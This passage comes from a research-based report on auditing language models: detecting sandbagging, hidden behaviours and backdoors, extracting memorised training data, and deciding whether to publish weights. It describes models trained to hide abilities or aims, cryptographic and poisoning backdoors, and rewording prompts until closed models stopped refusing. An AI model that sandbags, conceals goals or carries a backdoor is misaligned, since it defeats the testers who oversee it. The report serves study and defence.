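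In another 80 hours, the investigators could also train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored both underperforming models to full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. The team classified two of the five models correctly, while random guessing would average 2.5.

The fine-tuning result is encouraging for anyone who only wants to know how capable a model is, because they don't need to know whether a missing ability was hidden deliberately. But training on different tests, or training the models not to refuse, didn't work, so testers need at least one correct answer to the kind of task they are testing. That may be hard to get for a dangerous task. Taylor and colleagues also warn that performance locked behind a password may be easier to restore than performance a model withholds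 for reasons of its own.

#### When prompting works as well or better

Looking inside a model is not always the best way to find what it hides. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and the third answered questions as if the user were a man or, in another version, a woman. A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret using different tools.

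When the researchers asked directly for the secret, prefilling worked best. Starting the answer with words such as "My secret is:" led to correct guesses more than 90 per cent of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. Getting the model to write the user's next message worked about as well, perhaps because it had learned to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant. Nothing worked well for the secret word, although asking for it in another language helped.

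Reading the activations also improved the guesses, but by less. One method, the *logit lens*, translates activations from a middle layer into the words they make most likely. Another, the *sparse autoencoder*, splits activations into features that people can often recognise. Neither method helps much if the model can refuse without using its secret, because the secret may then not appear in the activations.

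An early draft of the paper overstated how well these tools work. The researchers had trained two kinds of model almost entirely on material related to the secret, which left unusually clear traces in the activations. After they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the tools became less effective at finding the secret word. Other studies that use narrow training to plant a behaviour may overstate the tools' effectiveness in the same way.

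*AuditBench* compared more tools on more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. The table gives the percentage of investigations in which at least one guess was right.

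| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3 |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6 |
| Generating the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2 |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0 |

Without the helper model, the last three tools made no difference, partly because the investigator used them badly or not at all. Trying to make the models more honest backfired because they often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort pursuing them.

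Tools that read activations helped in some cases. With chat alone, the investigator found one group's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to regulation, asked about them, and found the bias in eight. With prefilling and prompts from the helper model, it found the bias in 15.

How the researchers trained a model often affected investigators' success more than which tool the investigators used. The easiest models to investigate had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest had learned it from example conversations and had also gone through training that penalised admitting it. Investigators succeeded with the hardest models only 22 per cent of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

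These studies count prefilling and plain-text continuation as black-box methods because neither involves reading the activations, but ordinary customers may be unable to use them. *Spilling the Beans* could not prefill answers on OpenAI's models because the company's interface did not allow it, whereas someone with a copy of the weights can. *AuditBench* did not let the investigator retrain the models, although retraining was the most useful method in the sandbagging game. The *AuditBench* results are a reason to try prompting before more elaborate tools, but they show little about what full access adds when testers use all of it.

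### What it means to find nothing

A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. Even a simple backdoor can be very hard to find by prompting. If the trigger is one sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 200,000 years. A search that uses gradients or activations may find the trigger much sooner.

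Cryptography can make a backdoor harder to find than that. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to add one to any classifier using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks its input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. Someone who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This guarantee does not cover a tester who can read the weights.

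Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay undetectable even to someone with full access to the model. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and training method but secretly chooses the random numbers that the method starts from. The person who receives the model can examine its weights, the training data and those random numbers. They proved that any efficient test able to tell the altered model from an honestly trained one could also be used to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. One version relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and another on that of finding a hidden pattern in random data.

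The proofs cover two simple kinds of model, not today's large language models. But if their assumptions hold, they rule out a general method for certifying that a model has no backdoors.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that an attacker plants by adding examples to the training data, where the secret rule affects only the labels, which mark whether the model should misbehave. If training on these examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this prediction.

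The argument assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor and is trying to work out the rule behind them. Kaneko says that detecting a backdoor is a separate problem. The argument also doesn't apply to an attacker who controls the random numbers, as in Goldwasser's construction, or who writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

A clean result is more reassuring when the tests are more likely to find a real problem. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests find 58 per cent of hidden aims, as the best tool in *AuditBench* did, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5 per cent. If they find only 22 per cent, it lowers the chance to 8 per cent. If the aim is hidden behind a backdoor that the tests can't detect, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

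Testers can estimate their detection rate by planting problems in copies of the model and having colleagues look for them. This estimate may be too high, since Sheshadri and colleagues warn that aims planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training. Fine-tuning won't reliably remove a backdoor that nobody has found. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoor can survive it.

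Another approach is to check how the developer trained the model. A customer who pays someone to train a model could supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the trainer followed the agreed method. Goldwasser and colleagues say that producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training. The proof would also be of little use to a customer who lets the trainer choose the method. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no such proof to check.

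## Recovering information stored in the weights

A model can also store parts of its training data. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar or programming, but it may be able to reproduce some passages word for word. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, say that a model has *memorised* a text if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. One way to do this is *extraction*, in which a user deliberately gets the model to generate the copy. The text may be a novel, a medical record or a password from a web page the developer collected. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of the sequences in their training data.

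### Calculating the chance of a passage

The usual test for memorised text takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. The software normally picks the most likely token at each step, so the result is yes or no. This can miss a passage that users would often see. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 100 per cent at 49 of the 50 steps, but at the other step gives it 45 per cent and a wrong token 55 per cent. Picking the most likely token never reproduces the passage, whereas ordinary sampling reproduces it 45 per cent of the time.

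Someone with the weights can calculate that chance exactly. The software runs the model once on all 100 tokens, and the model gives a probability for each token based on the real tokens before it. Multiplying the last 50 probabilities gives the chance that the model will produce the passage:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If each of the passage's 50 tokens has a probability of 0.986, the chance p that the model produces the whole passage is 0.986⁵⁰, or about 49 per cent. At 0.9 per token, the chance is only 0.5 per cent.

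A customer of a chatbot service usually can't see these probabilities and has to sample. When p is 0.001, it takes 1,000 attempts on average to produce the passage, and there is a 37 per cent chance that the first 1,000 will all fail. If p is one in a billion, sampling is impractical, but someone with the weights can still calculate p in a single pass if they already have the passage. Someone who doesn't have it may not recognise the right answer among 1,000 different outputs.

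A model can have a high success rate on an extraction test without having memorised anything. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the extreme example of a prompt that contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. Capable models succeed about as often with text they have never seen as with training text. Testers therefore need to run the same test on similar material from outside the training data.

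### Two hundred books in 14 open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used this calculation to measure how much of particular books a model had memorised. The study covered 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers have used for training. Half were a random sample, and the other half included popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

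The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated p for the second half of every window. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 windows. They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1 per cent, then calculated the share of the book's characters that lay in at least one extracted passage. The whole study took 394 processor-days, or about $19,000 at $2 an hour.

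Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with 96 per cent of the book in extracted passages. The table shows what percentage of that book, and of a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, remains in extracted passages when the minimum for p is higher.

| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
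| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Most of the books were more like *Sandman Slim*. In both Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 1 65B, extracted passages covered less than 2 per cent of most books, though they covered more than 10 per cent of many others. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of the passages in Books3. A low average therefore doesn't rule out that a model has memorised a few whole books.

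The amount recovered also differed between models of similar size. The same test recovered about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 6 per cent from Qwen 2.5 72B and 4 per cent from DeepSeek V1 67B.

The researchers checked the method on four books published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In one of them, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, none of the roughly 62,000 passages reached a p of 10⁻¹³ per cent. A passage therefore seems very unlikely to pass the 0.1 per cent threshold by chance. The test is more likely to miss memorised text. With a 50-token opening, it recovered about 12.5 per cent of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, but with an 800-token opening it recovered nearly 80 per cent.

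Counting only exact copies also misses some memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) included passages with small differences, which raised the extractable share of Wikipedia sequences in one open model from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent.

The sliding window is an impractical way to copy a book because the user must supply half the text, so Cooper and colleagues tried to regenerate *Harry Potter* from only its first six tokens. They used *beam search*, which follows several of the most likely continuations at once and keeps the best. Llama 3.1 70B tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so their software added the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly perfect copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Estimates based on sampling can understate how much text is extractable, since beam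 search often finds a near-exact copy of a passage in one try when sampling would need about 1,000. The researchers describe *Harry Potter* as an extreme case, unlike most of the other books they tested.

### Extraction from closed models

Extraction doesn't always require the weights. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book, asked them to continue it word for word, and then kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers varied the wording of the request at random until one version worked. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The share recovered includes only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words.

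| Model | Share of book recovered (%) | Rewordings needed | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | None | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model and reported the best run, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. They tried 13 books, mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, and most attempts still recovered 10 per cent of the book or less. They recovered none of a novel published in July 2025, after the training data for all four models ended.

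GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, but the researchers found more memorised text by starting again from later chapters. A tester with the weights wouldn't have this problem, because they can calculate p even if the model would refuse to answer.

Even that calculation can understate what the weights contain, because further training can make memorised text easier to reach. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) fine-tuned three models, which then reproduced as much as 85 to 90 per cent of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Training on synthetic text had much less effect. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) points out that only text from a model's earlier training counts as evidence of what the original weights contained, since the model could have learned the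 fine-tuning examples during the test.

### Recovering the examples used in later training

Developers often publish weights but keep secret the examples they used to turn the base model into an assistant. These examples are expensive to produce and can give a company an advantage over competitors. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to recover some of them.

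Chat models use special markers to show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. Developers usually introduce these markers only in the later stages of training, so a model associates them with the examples from those stages. On a commercial service, the company's software inserts the markers, but someone with the weights can give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write the rest. The result often resembles a training example.

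Barbero and colleagues generated a million texts this way from OLMo 2 13B, a model whose training data is public, and looked for the closest training example to each. They compared texts with an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice maths exercise but changed some of the wrong answers. The two versions scored 0.986 out of 1 on the embedding comparison but 0.699 on a letter-by-letter comparison, which is too low to count as memorised by the usual standard. The researchers estimate that letter-by-letter matching would miss at least nine-tenths of what the method can extract.

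A match in meaning is weaker evidence than an exact copy, because two exercises of the same type can score highly even if the model never saw the one its output resembles. But the researchers also found exact copies, including questions used in reinforcement learning. This surprised them, because that stage rewards good answers and doesn't directly train the model to reproduce the questions.

The researchers then trained a smaller OLMo base model on about 930,000 of the generated texts. It scored 60.5 per cent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 61.2 per cent for a model trained on the real examples. It did better at school mathematics but worse at following precise instructions, where it scored 50 per cent compared with 66. A competitor could therefore get much of the benefit of the secret data. The result doesn't show how much of that data the model that generated the texts had memorised,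 because training on its outputs is also distillation, which can work without any exact copies.

The method needs control over the markers, so it doesn't work directly on closed models. Without the original training data, someone using the method could collect plausible examples but couldn't tell which were real.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

When a developer publishes both a base model and a fine-tuned version, the difference between their weights also contains information about the fine-tuning examples. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this difference to search a large collection of public text for substitutes for those examples.

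Let θ₀ be the weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ the weights afterwards. For each public text x, the software calculates u(x), the change that one training step on x would make to the weights. It then looks for a set of texts S whose changes together point towards the fine-tuned model, so that

$$\sum_{x \in S} u(x) \cdot (\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

is large. In a model with only two weights, suppose fine-tuning changed them by (2, 1). A text that would change them by (1, 1) scores 3, and one that would change them by (−1, 1) scores −1, so the first is a better substitute. Choosing the highest scores one by one tends to give many nearly identical texts, so the software takes into account what it has already chosen. It also uses only the model's last layer, to save computing.

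In one test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news stories into four subjects. They then used the method to choose 1,000 Wikipedia passages and had the fine-tuned model label them. A new model trained on these passages sorted 80 per cent of stories correctly, compared with 66 per cent for one trained on randomly chosen passages and 88 per cent for one trained on the real examples. On a task with 14 categories, the method reached 60 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for random passages and 88 per cent for the real examples.

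The method reproduces the effect of the data much better than it recovers the data itself. On the news task, the measured distance between the chosen texts and the real ones fell only from 1.11 to 1.07, because the method can choose only texts that are already in the public collection and so can't recover a private document that isn't there. It also requires both sets of weights and some knowledge of how the developer trained the model. Morris and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

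Comparing activations can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning without any collection of candidate texts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 unrelated web texts. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated the average difference

$$\delta = \text{mean}(h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}})$$

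where h is the activation in a middle layer. They translated δ into the words it made most likely, and also added a larger multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote. One of their models had learned to love cats from training on nothing but lists of numbers. With δ added, it brought cats into a joke about a barista and a physicist.

The researchers tested 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. An AI investigator that had the results of these comparisons and could send the model five prompts identified the general subject for 91 per cent of the models. Without the comparisons, it did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. It identified specific details, such as the false facts themselves, for 30 per cent of the models with the comparisons and 1 per cent without them.

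The traces were strong because every example in the fine-tuning data had something in common. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the investigators could no longer reliably identify the subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The method is useful for checking a modified model from a stranger if the original is available, but a clean result doesn't rule out fine-tuning on mixed data.

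### Membership inference

*Membership inference* means trying to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, even if the model can't reproduce it. A patient might want to know whether a developer used their medical record, and an author might want to know the same about their book.

The simplest method measures the model's error on the text, since models tend to predict text better if they trained on it. But a nursery rhyme is easier to predict than a tax form whether or not the model has seen either. A stronger method therefore trains many *reference models*, some with the text and some without it, and compares the target model's error ℓ with both groups:

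$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\ell \mid \text{trained on the text})}{P(\ell \mid \text{not trained on the text})}$$

Suppose the error averages 2.0 for models that trained on the text and 2.1 for those that didn't, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases. If the target model's error is 2.0, the likelihood ratio Λ is about 1.65. That raises the chance that the text was in the training data from, say, 50 per cent to 62 per cent, which is far from proof.

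Researchers usually report the *AUC*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

#### Why early results looked better

Several studies of membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data, reported an AUC of about 0.8 for large language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that these studies often used text from before the model's training cutoff as training examples and newer text for comparison. The two groups therefore differed in date as well as membership, and a program could separate them by the names of new products or politicians. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites work in which a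 classifier that didn't use the model also got a high AUC on groups like these. When other researchers drew both groups from the same collection, the attacks did barely better than guessing.

It can also be unclear what counts as being in the training data. A developer may have left out a news article but included ten websites that quote most of it. Or a model may have trained on a paraphrase that contains someone's private information but doesn't match the original. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" for this reason.

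#### What stronger tests found

To test whether weak methods were to blame, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. With 128 reference models for each target, the attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 whenever they trained the targets on each text once, as is usual. When they trained a small model with two passes over half as much data, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

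The study found no correlation between how easily a text could be identified as training data and how easily it could be extracted, so a failed membership test is no evidence that a text is safe from extraction. The membership attack is also far too expensive to use on leading models. Training 128 reference models at the $78 million each that RAND cited for GPT-4 would cost about $10 billion, and having the target's weights does not reduce that cost.

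More recent methods do little better. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) tested 18 methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data. It used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, and carefully matched the texts from inside and outside that data. The best AUC was 0.68. When the two groups differed in other ways, the AUC of methods that need no labelled examples changed by as much as 0.42. Carefully selected mathematical text was much easier to detect than other kinds.

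Combining weak evidence from thousands of texts can support a conclusion about whether a model was trained on a whole collection, such as an author's complete works. But this requires comparison texts that the model wasn't trained on and that are similar in every other respect, and an outsider seldom has a suitable set. For a single text, extraction is better evidence. If a model reproduces several pages of a book whose text appears nowhere else, its developer almost certainly trained it on those pages.

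### What to check before release

Because the developer has the training data, testers can search it before a release for personal records, passwords, access keys and text under restrictive licences, then measure how much of that material the model has memorised. The search should include data from the later stages of training, which may contain customers' conversations or material that a contractor supplied under licence.

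Models appear more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured how often models completed passages from their own training data. An open model called Comma reproduced 0.9 per cent of the passages that appeared once and 48.5 per cent of those that appeared at least ten times, though the second group contained only 26 passages. For OLMo 3, the rates were 0.2 and 2.8 per cent. Removing duplicates before training should therefore reduce leakage, but it won't protect every record that appears only once.

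A probability threshold that works for books can be too high for short secrets. Someone guessing a random six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. A model that gives the real code a probability of 0.01 per cent is 100 times as likely to produce it, yet falls below the 0.1 per cent that Cooper and colleagues required. Testers should compare the real code with many random codes of the same format. If the real one consistently ranks near the top, the model has probably memorised it.

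Testers should prompt the model with the exact words that precede the secret in the training data, which give the best chance of finding memorised material. They should also try prompts that an attacker could plausibly write, such as a person's name and employer. Both tests should be run on the base model and on a copy with its refusals removed. Fine-tuning a copy on unrelated text may reveal more memorised material.

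If a password or access key is found in the weights, the best response is to cancel it, which makes every copy harmless. When the information can't be cancelled, as with a home address or a diagnosis, the developer has to remove it from the training data and retrain the model, because unlearning often only hides information.

### Are the weights a copy in law?

Copyright law gives owners control over copies of their works, so it matters whether a model that has memorised a book counts as a copy of it. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that it does, and that the copy exists in the weights whether or not anyone prompts the model to reproduce the book.

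Two European courts reached different conclusions in November 2025. In a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, a Munich court ruled that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained unlawful copies of song lyrics. It held that the lyrics counted as copies even though they were stored as probability values, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. European law allows some copying for text and data mining, but the court said this covers temporary analysis, not lasting copies in a model. It also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the lyrics in the chatbot's answers. OpenAI's appeal was pending when Ahmed and colleagues published their study in January 2026.

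The High Court in London ruled that the weights of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, did not store the photographs that the company had copied from Getty Images for training. Mondaq's *AI And Copyright* explains that the court saw the weights as patterns learned from the images. The London and Munich cases differed in evidence as well as law. The Munich court had seen the chatbot reproduce the lyrics, while Getty had dropped its claim about the generator's output by the end of the trial, as Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* recounts. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as current on 23 November.

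The main American rulings have addressed other questions. In a case against Anthropic, a court held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which requires no permission, but that downloading and keeping pirated books was not. In July 2026, a judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement over the pirated copies, and authors can still sue over the models' outputs, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). In September, a federal appeals court ruled against the legal research company ROSS Intelligence for training on a competitor's summaries of court decisions. But ROSS's product only retrieved existing passages, and Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* notes that the court left open the question of generative models.

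Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this the most likely result under current law but unsatisfying as policy. Lemley had represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases but had no clients when the article appeared.

Under such a test, the outcome could depend on which tools a court considers. Regenerating *Harry Potter* from Llama took six tokens and about 100 lines of routine code, but the code used beam search, which commercial services normally don't offer. The outcome would also differ from book to book, so Cooper and colleagues think class actions, in which one case covers many authors, are a poor fit for claims about memorisation.

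Developers of open-weight models face more legal risk because they distribute the weights. American courts can award up to $150,000 per infringed work and order infringing copies destroyed. If Llama 3.1 70B is legally a copy of *Harry Potter*, every download may count as distributing the book, and Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimate that the model has been downloaded a million times. They see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones. However, they think lawmakers may be less willing to protect a developer who made memorisation more likely, for example by deliberately including the same book many times in the training data.

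## Deciding whether to publish the weights

A developer cannot take back published weights, so any testing that might change the decision has to happen before release. The developer tests the model without the online service's filters, estimates what the most dangerous modified copy could do, and compares that with what attackers already have. It then considers more limited forms of access than a public download, and records who made the decision and why.

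Developers have no common standard for deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warned in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that one company could publish, after minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Tse and colleagues published a framework in November 2026 that is a useful yardstick because it deals specifically with open-weight models, but it is not neutral. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai, and it presents the release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as a good example. The other five work for Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that DeepSeek hired to assess one of its models.

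### Testing the copy an attacker would run

When a company publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without the filters that the company's online service uses. DeepSeek now requires models it may publish to be tested without such filters, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). These tests still leave the model's trained refusals in place, which an attacker can remove cheaply.

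Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess what someone could get out of the weights by fine-tuning, and they call worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. They sort possible attackers into four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on jailbreaks and tools that others have published
- skilled developers with one machine and public fine-tuning software
- professional teams that can retrain the whole model and build agents around it
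- well-resourced groups with data, money and computing comparable to a developer's

Amateurs can download copies of a model that others have altered. A developer worried about amateurs should therefore start its estimate of what they could do from the best version a professional team might share, rather than test only the changes an amateur could make.

The framework calls for new tests after any change to the training data, the later training, the architecture or the model's tools, because such a change can make old results misleading. It also calls for new tests when the form of release changes. If a company tested a model for its online service with filters and account bans in place, it cannot reuse the result to justify releasing the weights for download. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) notes that under DeepSeek's policy, approval for the online service does not authorise publication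 of the weights.

### Marginal risk

The worst case alone does not settle the matter, because attackers may already be able to do the same things with other tools. Marginal risk is the difference between the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights and the expected harm if it doesn't:

$$\Delta = H_{\text{published}} - H_{\text{withheld}}$$

Tse and colleagues write that releasing a model adds very little risk if it only lets people do what they can already do cheaply by other means. They cite *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) for this argument.

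Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 1,000 times a year and succeed 2 per cent of the time with existing tools. With a new open-weight model, they would succeed 2.5 per cent of the time. If they all switched to the model, it would be used in 25 successful attacks a year. Since 20 attacks would have succeeded without it, the release would add five.

The same example shows how a developer can underestimate the added risk. If the new model is so easy to use that criminals make 1,400 attempts, 35 succeed, which is 15 more than without the release. A capability test misses the extra attempts because it measures only the success rate. The US company Thinking Machines Lab reports in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that it also considered whether its model's accessibility, ease of customisation, and handling of images and sound would make harmful abilities easier to use.

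The choice of baseline can also distort the result. A closed model is a fair comparison only if attackers can get dangerous help from it. Anthropic found that prompts that got GLM-5.3 to do harmful work failed on Claude with its safeguards on, so attackers may not be able to use a closed model of equal ability instead. Other open-weight models, fine-tuned with the same effort, are a better baseline. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't include a systematic comparison of this kind.

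When the added risk is close to zero, modest benefits justify a release. Open weights let a hospital keep patient records on its own machines, let speakers of small languages adapt a model that its developer never tuned for them, and let outside researchers check the developer's claims.

### When small steps add up

If every developer compares its model only with the one before, nothing limits the total risk. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss also raised this problem. Suppose 20 attacks a year succeed today and developers publish any model that adds fewer than five. Ten releases that each add four will all pass, and 60 attacks a year will then succeed. The ten models may come from ten companies, each of which can truthfully say it added little.

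Publishing a model's weights can do harm even if a rival is about to publish a model just as good. If the rival is four months behind, publishing now gives attackers the new ability four months sooner and defenders four months less to prepare. Both companies may also be reasoning that holding back would achieve nothing, in which case each publishes because it expects the other to.

An absolute threshold limits the total directly. With a limit of 40 successful attacks a year, the first five releases in the example would pass and the sixth would not, however little it added. The framework combines the two approaches. It sets *red lines*, which are outcomes that are unacceptable whatever other models can do, and compares the model with others to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. Tse and colleagues also want developers to check periodically whether risk has built up over a series of releases.

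Absolute thresholds also have problems. Once other companies' models have passed the threshold, keeping one more model private may prevent very little harm. Nobody can count attacks that haven't happened, so in practice the threshold is a test score or a description of a task that experts consider too dangerous. The Bulgarian news site Actualno quotes DeepSeek as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion.

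The right limit can also change, because in the framework it depends partly on how much harm a society can prevent or absorb. The same model becomes less dangerous if companies that make DNA to order screen every request, or if software makers patch flaws faster. Adjusting the limit for such changes makes sense, but a developer can also use this reasoning to justify moving a limit that its new model is about to cross. The justification is more convincing if the developer wrote down, before testing, what would warrant a change.

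### Staged release

A developer can widen access to a model in stages instead of going straight from keeping it private to publishing it. Thinking Machines Lab proposes that developers choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step, and use what they learn from it to decide on the next. Its examples of intermediate options include a monitored service, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. Tse and colleagues add downloads restricted to approved users.

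| Form of access | What the developer can learn | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored online service | What misuse people attempt and which prompts get past the safeguards | Accounts, filters and the model itself |
| Hosted fine-tuning | How customers' training weakens refusals | Customers' variants and the fine-tuning service |
| Vetted testers in a controlled setting | What a modified copy can do and which software needs patching | Access, as long as no copy has left |
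| Download for approved users | How the model behaves in other people's systems | Future downloads only |
| Public download | Which altered versions spread | Almost nothing |

The developer can answer only some questions at each stage. Vetted testers can measure how dangerous the model is, but their behaviour reveals little about how often the public would misuse it, because the developer chose them for being trustworthy. Even a group of ordinary users may be too small to show this. If one user in 10,000 would attempt something serious and 1,000 people have access, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of them will try. A trial with no serious misuse would therefore provide almost no evidence of what a million users would do.

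Restricting who can download the weights is much closer to full publication than it appears. If 200 organisations receive the files and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Letting organisations use the model in secure rooms or through remote interfaces avoids most of this risk.

The timing of a staged release is also hard to get right. Defenders need to work with a capable model to learn how to protect against it, but, as Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges, each time access is widened, more people could misuse it. The stages have to be long enough for defenders to act on what they find, and short enough that the model isn't out of date when they finish. The developer should also decide beforehand which findings would stop the next stage, because otherwise the stages only delay a release it has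 already decided on.

A licence can accompany any form of download, but it is weak protection against deliberate misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it. A licence gives a developer grounds to act against an identifiable company, but an anonymous attacker can ignore it. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions also tend to get lost when people upload modified versions. Someone who downloads an altered GLM-5.3 should therefore check the licence that Z.ai published with the original weights, because the altered copy may come with different terms or none.

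### Recording the decision

A written record lets others check the decision later and makes it harder for the developer to adjust its standards after seeing the results. For each type of harm, DeepSeek's policy requires the company to record the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions. Recording both contributions answers much of the objection about small steps, provided that the company acts on the cumulative one.

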